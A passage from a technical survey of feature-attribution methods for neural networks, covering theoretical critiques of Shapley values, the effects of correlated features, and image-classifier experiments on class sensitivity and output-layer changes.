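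For every non-categorical feature, or for ten sampled pixels in an image, they made 20 copies of the example with that feature moved by up to 10% of its range. Running the network on the copies gave the true answers to two questions:

1. Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan needs this answer.
2. Does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparable cases? A developer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark needs this one.

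They then tried to predict the answers from the attributions, using the signed score for the first question and its absolute size for the second, with 40 cut-offs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method did much better than chance on the images.

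The results for the first question probably make the methods look worse than they need to. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline, so the score and the weight have opposite signs when the value is below the baseline. The tabular data were centred on zero, so with a baseline of zero, a rule that reads positive scores as "raise this feature" would fail for roughly half of all inputs, even on a linear model. A careful reader could avoid this by dividing each score by that difference. The sign reversal may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value can then be below it.

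The second question uses only the size of the score, so it doesn't have the sign problem, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly did badly on it too. A score's size is still an imperfect guide, because it shrinks when a feature is close to its baseline.

### Asking the model directly

For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. They calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Suppose that the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and that somewhere within a range of length δ it moves by at least ε. It must then differ from its original value over a stretch of about 2ε/L, so a random query finds a difference with probability 2ε/(Lδ). After n queries,

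sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The specificity is 1, because an output that never changes can't produce a false alarm. If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. (A change that peaks at the very edge of the range covers a shorter stretch and needs more queries.)

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten pixels under a watermark, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for one watermark but not for a search through all possible groups of pixels. Direct querying also requires a precise question, and people often use attributions because they don't yet have one. But each run returns the outputs for all the classes, so there is little need to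 choose between logits and contrasts.

Even if we know that the output can't change faster than L, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores don't in general determine a model's behaviour, because the counterexamples can also satisfy that limit. The scores do determine the behaviour of a linear model, since dividing a score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the weight. This does not hold for additive models with curved parts, as the one-feature table shows.

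Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes to the input, gradients can distinguish a sensitive output from an insensitive one without error. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for these small changes, because their scores depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, however far away that is. The theorem doesn't make any score false. For example, the +3 for the drug dose is exactly the difference in output between a dose of 3 and no dose.

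### Irrelevant features with the largest Shapley values

A second criticism comes from logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a strict definition of relevance. A set of features counts as an explanation if keeping their values fixed guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take, and if removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

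One of their examples has three yes/no features. If x1 is on, the class is the value of x2, and if x1 is off, the class is the value of x3. For the input (1, 0, 1), the class is 0. Fixing x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 is the only minimal way to guarantee this class, so x3 is irrelevant. If all eight inputs are equally likely, x3 still gets a Shapley value of +0.125 for class 1, compared with −0.25 for x1 and −0.375 for x2.

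In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), the irrelevant feature comes out on top. The classifier is a decision tree with four yes/no features, and it predicts class 1 only if x1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When everything is off, it predicts class 0. Keeping x2, x3 and x4 off guarantees that prediction, and x1 belongs to no minimal set. The Shapley values for class 1 are:

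| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | +0.172 | −0.120 | −0.120 | −0.120 |

These values are exact, so they can't be blamed on the approximations in SHAP's software.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 1.9% of them, an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. Across all pairs of function and input, the first problem occurs in 0.16% and the second in 10%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, but the proof doesn't show how common the problem is in trained models.

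#### Classes as numbers

The Shapley values in these examples come from averaging the number of the predicted class. With classes 0 and 1, this makes sense because the average is the share of inputs the classifier puts in class 1. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds counterexamples with three or more classes, where the numbers are arbitrary labels and renumbering the classes can change the scores.

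The three-class example shows how much the scores can depend on how the classes are numbered. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and suppose that the tie there goes to C. The classifier then predicts C at (0, 0), A with only x1 on, B with only x2 on, and A with both on. At (1, 1), x1 is relevant, because keeping it on guarantees A, and x2 is irrelevant. If A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, x1 scores −1.5 and x2 scores −0.5. If we swap the numbers of A and B, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores −1, so only the irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.

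SHAP scores computed on logits or probabilities don't have this defect, but a user can introduce it by giving the kernel explainer a function that returns class numbers.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, replace the class number with a test of whether the prediction is the same as for the original input. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) writes this test as a function equal to 1 if the class is the same and 0 otherwise. In the three-class example, x1 now scores 1 and x2 scores 0, however we number the classes. But in a two-class problem, the test only reproduces or reverses the class number. In the four-feature tree, the scores change sign and x1 still has the largest score.

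Removing that problem requires computing Shapley values from a different function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes its function from voting games, where a coalition either wins or loses. If a set of features counts as 1 when it guarantees the prediction and as 0 otherwise, x2, x3 and x4 score one third each and x1 scores zero. However, a set that almost guarantees the prediction also counts as 0.

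The group's position has therefore changed. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", whereas Létoffé and colleagues blame only the function used in the formula. Yet the abstract of *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites the use of Shapley values in this field as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

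#### The reply that Shapley values answer a different question

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the two approaches have different purposes. Huang and Marques-Silva mention a related criticism of earlier work, that some explainers are meant to rank features by importance rather than select a sufficient set.

The reply seems largely right about the four-feature tree. Relevance concerns which features secure the prediction, while a Shapley value measures how the average output changes as we learn the features one by one. Someone who knows nothing about the input gives class 1 a probability of 3/16. If they learn that x1 is off, they should double it to 3/8, because class 1 is impossible when x1 is on. So x1 being off is evidence for class 1, but the other three features outweigh it.

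Marques-Silva and Huang reject the opposite sign as a justification for the result, since x1 plays no part in producing class 0 or in changing it. They also found irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones of the same sign in 12% of the functions. But the axiom that a feature without influence scores zero covers only features that never change the output, and x1 does change it for some inputs.

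Relevance also ignores any effect that does not change the predicted class. At (1, 1) in the three-class example, x2 is irrelevant to the prediction of A, although switching it off raises A's probability by about 12 percentage points. A patient whose risk had changed that much would want to know. The counterexamples still show that the feature with the longest bar in a SHAP chart may not be the one the decision depended on.

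### Credit for features that the model never reads

The four-feature tree does use x1 for some inputs, but conditional removal can also assign credit to a feature that appears nowhere in a model. Bilodeau and colleagues note that Merrick and Taly had found this, as had Janzing and colleagues.

Take a model whose logit for class A is 3x1, and which never reads x2. Suppose that each feature is on in half the data, and that the two features agree in 90% of cases. For the input (1, 1), conditional removal gives these average logits:

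| Known features | Average logit of A |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| x1 | 3 |
| x2 | 2.7 |
| Both | 3 |

Learning x2 first raises the average by 1.2, because x1 is then probably on as well, while learning it after x1 adds nothing. The Shapley value of x2 is therefore 0.6, and that of x1 is 0.9. If the two features always agreed, each would get 0.75. Interventional removal gives x2 zero in both cases, because changing x2 never changes the output.

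Suppose a lender's model never reads an applicant's age, but does read how long they have held an account. Conditional removal could still give age a substantial score. That score might help an investigator looking for stand-ins for age, but it would mislead someone trying to find out which columns the model reads. By default, SHAP's tree explainer follows the tests in the trees, so it avoids this particular mistake and gives a score of zero to any feature that no tree tests.

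### Suppressor variables

Interventional scores can also mislead readers who use them to draw conclusions about the world rather than the model. For example, a suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but helps the model correct another feature. It receives credit because the model uses it.

A hypothetical test strip reads 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, but adds 1 in a warm room. Half the patients are sick, half the rooms are warm, and the two are unrelated. Let x1 be the reading, and let x2 be 1 if the room is warm and 0 otherwise. The best model computes x1 − x2, which recovers the patient's condition exactly.

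A sick patient in a cold room has a reading of 1 and a temperature value of 0. The averages are 1 for the reading and 0.5 for the temperature. With the data as the baseline, interventional removal gives:

- reading: 1 − 1 = 0
- room temperature: −(0 − 0.5) = +0.5

The thermometer gets all the credit for the diagnosis, even though its reading alone carries no information about it. A reading of 1 could come from a sick patient in a cold room or a healthy patient in a warm room, and only the room temperature distinguishes the two cases. Conditional removal splits the credit equally between the reading and the room temperature, with 0.25 for each.

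These scores are faithful to the model, and a deletion test would confirm them, since replacing the temperature changes the output. But it would be a mistake to conclude that cold rooms are a sign of illness. A researcher who uses attributions to look for biological markers could make this mistake even with a more accurate attribution method. Checking whether each highly scored feature is, by itself, associated with the class would at least raise the question of whether it is a marker.

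### Correlated features and rankings that depend on the training run

Correlated features can also make attributions change when someone retrains the model, even if its outputs on the data stay the same. When x1 and x2 always have the same value in the training data, as in the earlier example, one training run might produce 3x1 + x2 for the logit of A, and another might produce x1 + 3x2. The two models agree on every input in the data. At (1, 1), interventional removal gave x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and 0.5 for the first model, but it gives them 0.5 and 1.5 for the second.

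Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They study a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and ask for a ranking with three properties:

- **Faithful:** whenever one feature has a higher importance than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
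- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides between every two features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in some model and the second is more important in another. The proof starts with two such features, x1 and x2. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say x1. If the ranking is also stable, it must put x1 higher for every model. But x2 is more important in some model, so the ranking is unfaithful for that model.

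Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and it needs no assumption beyond that one. They describe the proof as deliberately simple, so the main question is whether the assumption holds. They give one clear case where it does, in which swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the model class allows the swap. Then for any model that relies more on x1, there is an equally accurate model that relies more on x2.

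Training may not produce both twins. Their argument that it does assumes a training procedure that treats the features alike and involves chance, and they describe one step, which rules out exact ties, as informal. Correlation between the features is not enough, because if x1 is a slightly better measurement than x2, every training run might produce a model that relies more on x1, and the theorem would not apply. Still, the problem seems common in practice, since Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

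The type of model affects how unequal the importances of two correlated features become. In gradient boosting, each new tree works on what the earlier ones left unexplained. Once the trees have used one of the features, only a share 1 − ρ² of the other's variance is new, where ρ is the correlation between them. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two importances, which is 5.3 when ρ = 0.9. They measured much lower ratios, about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, so the formula is only a rough guide. In a random forest, where the trees don't depend on one another, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

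Their remedy is to train many models, average the importances and accept ties between interchangeable features. This gives up completeness to gain stability. It suits a scientist who wants to know what models of this kind generally learn from the data. It is less useful to a lender who has to explain a refusal, because the refusal came from a single model, in which one of the two features may have counted for more. Switching to conditional removal would produce a tie in the example above, where the features are exact copies, but according to Caraker and colleagues it doesn't resolve the conflict in general if the features have equal causal effects.

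The four-line proof doesn't depend on where the importances come from, so it also applies to one class's scores for a single input. For logits, its assumption holds even when the features are uncorrelated. Subtracting 3x1 from every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but puts x2 ahead of x1 for class A, so no fixed ranking of the two features for A's logit is faithful to both versions of the model. Explaining a probability or a contrast between two classes removes this source of disagreement, but not the disagreement caused by correlated features.

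## Experiments that change the explained class or the output layer

The theorems so far show how attributions can fail. To find out which failures occur in practice, researchers have run experiments on image classifiers that hold almost everything fixed. Some use the same network and photograph and change only the class that the method explains. Others change the output layer, which turns the network's last features into logits.

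The first kind of experiment measures class sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the user picks a different class for the same input. Picking a different class may not visibly change the explanation.

### One map for the zebra and the elephant

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested layer-wise relevance propagation on three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three most likely classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the hundred most likely. The four maps were almost identical. When a photograph contained a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" map and the "elephant" map each showed both animals.

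They explain this by the route the scores take back through the network. A neuron receives no score if it was off for this photograph, or if its value was dropped by a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each small region. Which neurons are excluded depends on the photograph but not on the class, so the same pixels receive scores whichever class the user picks.

This explains which pixels receive scores, but not why the scores are nearly equal across classes. A likely reason is that Gu and colleagues followed only positive weights in all but the first layer. Each neuron then divides its score among its inputs in positive shares that add up to one, and repeating this averages out the differences between classes. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its score to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. Class A's whole score starts at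 the first neuron and class B's at the second. One layer down, the first neuron has a score of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. After two layers its scores are 0.52 and 0.48, and after three they are 0.504 and 0.496. With negative weights, shares can be above one or below zero, so the differences need not shrink.

To make the maps depend on the class, Gu and colleagues developed contrastive relevance propagation:

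1. Propagate the logit of "zebra" back to the pixels as usual.
2. Propagate the same amount back from an opposite concept, "non-zebra". One version divides the amount equally among all the other classes, and another reverses the sign of the weights for "zebra" in the last layer.
3. Subtract the second map from the first and replace negative values with zero.

On the VGG16 network, the map for "zebra" now showed only zebras and the map for "elephant" only elephants, even in photographs with a herd of each. The maps for closely related classes still looked alike.

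Gu and colleagues also ran a small deletion test. They covered the highest-scoring point for the correct class with a 9-by-9 patch of average pixel values, and measured how far the output for that class fell:

| Point chosen by | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive version, equal division | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive version, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
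| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrastive versions did better than the original on both networks, but guided backpropagation had the largest drop on VGG16. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, and its maps hardly depend on the class. A map that marks the main object can pass a deletion test for the correct class, because the object matters to that class. The test would have to include other classes to detect that the map hardly changes between them.

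### Which methods respond to the class

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, compared seven existing methods on a photograph of a dog and a cat. Guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution each gave nearly the same map for "bull mastiff" as for "tiger cat". SmoothGrad's maps differed more between the two classes, but its map for the cat also included the dog.

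They then measured the distance between the maps for two arbitrary classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The distance was large for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of relevance propagation that also follows negative weights, but small for guided backpropagation and a related method, Deconvnet.

These results help explain the zebra maps. Deng and colleagues found that plain gradients respond to the class, although Gu and colleagues thought that the on/off patterns also made these gradients insensitive to it. Deep Taylor decomposition passes through the same patterns but follows only positive weights, and it does not respond to the class. The positive weights therefore seem to matter more than the patterns.

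However, distances between maps can be misleading. Deep Taylor decomposition had larger distances than guided backpropagation, but only because its map was blank whenever the class had a negative logit. When the logits of two classes had the same sign, their maps were almost identical.

Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion about some methods in their tutorial *Robust Explainability*. They explained one image with seven methods, changed the target class, and calculated the rank correlation between each method's new maps and its map for the true class. They judged most of the methods insensitive to the class and named Grad-CAM as the exception.

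The result of changing the explained class can depend on how a method displays its scores. Basic saliency maps, for example, show the absolute value of the gradient. In a two-class model, the log-odds gradients for the two classes are equal and opposite, so the two saliency maps would be identical and have a perfect rank correlation, even though every feature counts for one class and against the other.

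### The CASE experiments

Grad-CAM did much worse in a larger study. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made two maps for each photograph, one for the likeliest class and one for the second likeliest. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured the overlap between the two sets. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is lenient, since two random selections of 5% would share only about 5% of their pixels.

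The study covered four networks, with up to 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each. It compared Grad-CAM with four relatives that weight the activation maps differently, and with CASE, a new method that Williamson and colleagues designed to separate the classes. The results on ImageNet were:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
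| AblationCAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The five older methods failed in 10 of their 20 pairings with networks. The failures were clear, with overlaps mostly above 50%, except for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, which was borderline.

A method can pass without producing good maps. ScoreCAM passed on ResNet, but its maps in the example images for that network are either identical for the two classes or missing.

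The second data set, CIFAR-100, contains small pictures in 100 classes. Williamson and colleagues trained DenseNet on it five times from different random starts, and every method passed each time. They report CIFAR-100 results only for DenseNet, so the evidence about the other three networks comes from ImageNet alone.

#### A different layer reverses DenseNet's result

All six methods passed on DenseNet when they used its last convolutional layer. When Williamson and colleagues switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, with the same network, photographs and predictions, only CASE and ScoreCAM passed.

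Williamson and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse activity. In the convolutional layer, fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, while the normalisation layer had about 1,050. They argue that a few selective channels give each class its own pattern, and that having many active channels makes the classes harder to tell apart.

Another possible explanation is DenseNet's design. Each layer adds a few channels to those of the earlier layers, and the classifier uses them all. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolutional layer contributes 32 of the classifier's 1,920 channels, so a map from that layer leaves out most of the channels used to compute the logits. The normalisation layer includes all 1,920, so its maps, which overlap more, may describe the predictions better.

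#### How CASE removes what the classes share

For each class, CASE finds the three classes with which the network most often confuses it on held-out photographs. It calculates the gradients of their scores with respect to the activation maps and takes the average, ḡ. From the gradient g of the class it is explaining, it then removes the part that points in the same direction as ḡ:

g⊥ = g − (g · ḡ / |ḡ|²) ḡ

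Finally, it multiplies g⊥ by the activation maps and replaces negative values with zero. A small step along g⊥ raises the score of the explained class without changing the average score of the rival classes.

In the three-class example, let B be the only rival of A. The gradients of their logits are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Both g · ḡ and |ḡ|² are 5, so CASE subtracts B's gradient exactly once and leaves (2, −1), which is also the ordinary contrast between A and B. If we first subtract 2x1 from every logit, the gradients become (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and the same formula gives (1.2, 0.6). The score of x2 changes from negative to positive, although all the predictions are the same. Ordinary subtraction gives (2, −1) both times. Projection makes the maps for different classes look more different, but the maps still depend on terms added to every logit.

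The projection would also leave an empty map if the two gradients pointed in exactly the same direction, but Williamson and colleagues found no such case among the 4,774 maps they checked. The results changed little with one, five or ten rival classes instead of three.

A low overlap is partly a consequence of how such methods work. Suppose we subtract B's map from A's to explain A, subtract A's map from B's to explain B, and remove the negative values from both. The two results can't share a highlighted pixel, even if the original maps were pure noise. CASE doesn't separate the classes this completely, but its low overlap is still only weak evidence that its maps are correct.

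Williamson and colleagues therefore added a deletion test that removed the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On ConvNeXt, the average drop was 0.205 for CASE and about 0.17 for AblationCAM and LayerCAM. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG, the drop for CASE was 0.132, significantly smaller than the drops for ScoreCAM (0.147) and LayerCAM (0.154). Grad-CAM++ is also listed in the paper's discussion as beating CASE on VGG, but that method's reported drop was only 0.102, the smallest of all.

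Williamson and colleagues suggest that the regions that distinguish two classes are not always the ones that most support the prediction. For example, evidence shared by two kinds of shark doesn't help distinguish them but rules out hundreds of other classes, so removing it can greatly lower the probability of the predicted shark.

### Similar maps and shared evidence

An attribution method can be correct and still give similar maps for two classes. For example, a model with logits 5x1 + x2 for class A and 4x1 + x2 for class B uses the two inputs in nearly the same way for both classes, so exact attributions must look alike. The small difference in the weight of x1 decides between the classes. Attributing the difference between the two logits would show this, but a separate map for each class would mostly show what the classes share.

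The CASE test is especially open to this objection because it compares the two most likely classes. On ImageNet these are often closely related, and the evidence for both lies on the same animal. Williamson and colleagues say that maps for related classes should differ less than maps for unrelated ones, but their table of results does not separate the two cases. The maps are also coarse, because the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 normally divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid. The top 5% of pixels therefore cover an area of about two and a half cells. If both classes depend mainly on the animal's head, we should expect a large overlap.

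The case against relevance propagation is stronger, because its maps barely changed even for classes picked at random, while the contrastive version showed clear differences between classes for the same network and photographs. So the network contained class-specific evidence that the original maps did not show.

Nielsen and colleagues point out that it is hard to separate an explanation method's errors from the model's own. Running the model again can help. If the map for "elephant" includes the zebra, we can cover the zebra and see whether the "elephant" logit falls. If it does, the map was right to include the zebra. The network may treat zebras as a sign of the savannah.

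Networks do rely on surroundings in this way. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* describes a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs that always showed waterbirds by water and landbirds on land. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 41% when the birds appeared in the wrong surroundings. A map that highlighted the water would correctly show what the network relied on, even though it would look wrong to a birdwatcher.

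### An altered network with the same predictions

Changing the output layer makes for a cleaner experiment, because the researcher can guarantee that the predictions stay the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet and added the quantity t to the logit of every class:

t = 10 × Σ_k A_k(0, 0)

Here A_k(0, 0) is the activation of channel k in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer. Since t is the same for all classes, no probability changes.

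Grad-CAM on the logit of "soccer ball" marked the ball in a photograph for the original network and the upper left corner for the altered network. The altered network's map also marked that corner for the class "maze", for which the original map had followed the lines painted on the grass, and for a dog in another photograph. The maps based on probabilities were the same for both networks.

With logits, the altered network would probably fail a class-sensitivity test that the original might pass. The failure would not be due to how the network uses evidence, since its predictions do not depend on t at all. For the same reason, a map that marks the corner shows nothing about the predictions. This differs from the case of a network that recognises horses by a watermark, where a map that marks the watermark shows a real fault in the model.

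More training would not repair the maps, because the gradient of the loss with respect to t is zero. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone with access to a model repository could make such a change to undermine trust in a model, and that users who checked only its predictions would not notice. They illustrate the effect with a few photographs and an alteration designed to produce it, so their experiment doesn't show how much the shared amount distorts the maps of ordinary networks.

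### The grid localisation test

Gairola and colleagues studied output layers that come from ordinary training. Their main measure was a grid localisation test, in which the researcher combines photographs of different classes into a grid and gives it to the network as a single image. For each class in the grid, the score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on that class's own photograph:

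score = positive attribution on the correct photograph / positive attribution on the whole grid

If a map spread its attribution evenly, it would score 25% on a two-by-two grid and 11% on a three-by-three grid.

The scores of 65.7% and 11.9% given earlier for the bighorn photograph come from this test. Gairola and colleagues made one of the two equivalent layers by adding the same list of numbers to each class's weights in the other.

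Our three-class example shows how such a change can alter the score. Let x1 stand for a photograph of A and x2 for a photograph of B, both present in the grid. The exact attributions then have these scores:

| Logits explained | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 67% |
| After subtracting 2x1 from every class | 50% | 100% |
| Centred | 100% | 100% |

All three versions give the same predictions, and every attribution is exactly right about its own logit.

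The test assumes that a photograph contains evidence only for its own class. But in the original logits, x1 raises the logit of B by 1. Attributing 1 to it is therefore correct, yet the test counts this against the score. On real images, a photograph of another animal on a rocky slope could also raise the logit of "bighorn". Gairola and colleagues accept that the grid gives the correct answer only approximately.

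The grid is also an unusual input for a network trained on single photographs, and the score leaves out negative attributions. Maps score higher if they show what separates the classes in the grid, so the score is a better test for "Why A rather than B?" than for "What raised A's logit?"

### Retraining only the output layer

In their main experiment, Gairola and colleagues froze a network and trained two new output layers on its features, one with cross-entropy, the usual loss for a softmax, and one with binary cross-entropy, the sigmoid loss described earlier. They expected binary cross-entropy to steer the layer towards class-specific features.

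The frozen networks had learned their features in several ways. One had trained on labelled photographs, three on photographs without labels (with the methods MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO), and one, CLIP, on images with text. With ResNet-50 networks and relevance propagation, the grid scores were:

| Source of the features | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 9% | 32% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
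| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Accuracy changed little with the new loss, falling by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for the three networks trained without labels and rising by 0.1 points for the one trained with labels.

Other methods improved too. On the network trained with labels, the score rose from 14% to 28% for Integrated Gradients and from 16% to 42% for Grad-CAM. LIME also improved, and ScoreCAM gained between 2 and 12 points on the networks trained without labels.

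The largest gains came from B-cos networks, whose layers weaken the response to inputs that do not line up with their weights. These networks have their own explanation method, and its score rose from 15% to 87% on a B-cos network trained with labels.

The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the product of gradient and input, which did not improve consistently on the conventional networks trained without labels. Gairola and colleagues blame noisy gradients for the product's inconsistency, and suggest that these networks lead Grad-CAM to mark the background.

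On vision transformers, a method that propagates scores through the attention layers gained between 4 and 16 points. Attention rollout gained up to 5 points, which is puzzling because it multiplies the attention matrices inside the network, and these should be the same whichever output layer is used.

The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs, where the researchers measured how much of the attribution fell inside a box around the object. For the transformer trained with DINO, the attention method gained 12 points on the grid but at most 1.5 points in this test. One possible reason is that the grid always contains photographs of other classes, so evidence shared between classes falls on the wrong photograph. In a photograph of a single object, shared evidence usually lies on the object itself and doesn't lower the score.

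Results were also mixed in a deletion test, in which Gairola and colleagues removed the least important pixels first and checked whether the prediction stayed stable. On conventional networks, only relevance propagation benefited consistently from binary cross-entropy.

#### What the gains mean

The equivalent layers prove that a shared amount can distort a map, but the retraining experiment doesn't prove that this amount caused the low scores. The new loss also changes the differences between the classes' weights, so retraining produces a different classifier with slightly different predictions, and its maps may be better because it uses the features differently. A more direct test would be to take the layer trained with cross-entropy and subtract the classes' average weights from each class's weights. This changes no prediction, so any improvement in the maps would have to come from removing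 the shared amount.

The way the output layer combines the features also affects the attributions. Gairola and colleagues replaced the single layer with a stack of three B-cos layers. On the DINO features, this raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the grid score of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. Stacks of conventional layers also raised accuracy but often lowered the grid score, so better predictions don't guarantee that the attributions fall on the right photograph.

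Oh and Noh avoid retraining the classifier itself. They keep the softmax layer for the predictions and add a second output layer with sigmoids, which they train with binary cross-entropy and use only for the heat maps. They tested the maps by keeping the highlighted parts of an image and measuring how far the confidence fell, so a smaller drop is better:

| Network, data and method | Softmax layer | Sigmoid layer |
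|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds, CAM | 44.2% | 13.9% |
| VGG-16, cars, Grad-CAM | 56.1% | 10.0% |
| VGG-16, birds, LayerCAM | 37.2% | 41.6% |
| VGG-16, cars, CAM | 31.5% | 43.6% |

Grad-CAM developed from CAM. Most combinations improved, but the one in the last row got much worse. When Oh and Noh used the maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16 but fell slightly on two other networks.

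Another problem with this arrangement is that the map describes the sigmoid layer, while the softmax layer alone makes the prediction. Even if the map scores well for locating the object, it does not explain the decision that the user received.

Subtracting maps avoids this. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* defines a ContrastiveCAM as the HiResCAM map of one class minus that of another. A region with a value of zero in all of a class's ContrastiveCAMs contributes nothing to the prediction. The method requires no retraining, but it gives the user one map for every rival class.

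### Why logit gradients look meaningful

Srinivas and Fleuret also tested their conjecture that logit gradients look orderly because networks learn how common different inputs are. If a class's logit is the log density of its images plus a constant, the logit's gradient points towards more typical images of that class.

They used a technique called score matching to strengthen this property. It trains the gradient of the logit to match the gradient of the true log-density. Nobody knows the true density, but an equivalent form of the objective needs only the model's own derivatives:

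J = E[ trace(∇²F_k) + ½ |∇F_k|² ] + constant

Minimising the first term makes the logit curve downwards around real images, and minimising the second brings its slope there close to zero. Minimising both places real images near the peaks of the density. The first term takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding a little noise to each image and measuring how the logit changed.

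They trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way, one with score matching and one with a reversed objective that pushes the first term up. A fourth had only a penalty on large gradients. To check what the networks had learned about typical images, they started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise a class's logit, and asked a separate classifier to identify the results:

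| Training | Accuracy | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

To test the gradients as explanations, they then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average pixel value and measured each network's remaining accuracy. The networks with score matching or the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the one with the reversed objective kept the least, as the conjecture predicts.

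Those networks might simply cope better with damaged images. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input images. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

This supports the link between good gradients and a good model of the data, but it is a problem for using gradients to understand a particular network. If another network's gradients predict a network's behaviour better than its own gradients do, a convincing gradient map may reflect what images of the class look like more than how the network tells the classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. If there is no alternative to them, they recommend using networks trained with score matching or the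 gradient penalty.

It is less clear from the experiment why ordinary networks have orderly gradients. The gradient penalty is not designed to fit the density of the data, yet it produced the most recognisable images, so smoothness may matter more than typicality. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training may itself restrain the gradients, but leave the question open. Their ordinary network also modelled the data poorly in one respect, since it assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones.

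## Tests of whether explaining one class makes it look too likely

Readers of an explanation often see only the few features with the highest scores. Jethani and colleagues argue that this can mislead them when the scores explain a single class. Features that count against the class rank low and are left out, so the class looks more likely than the model predicts.

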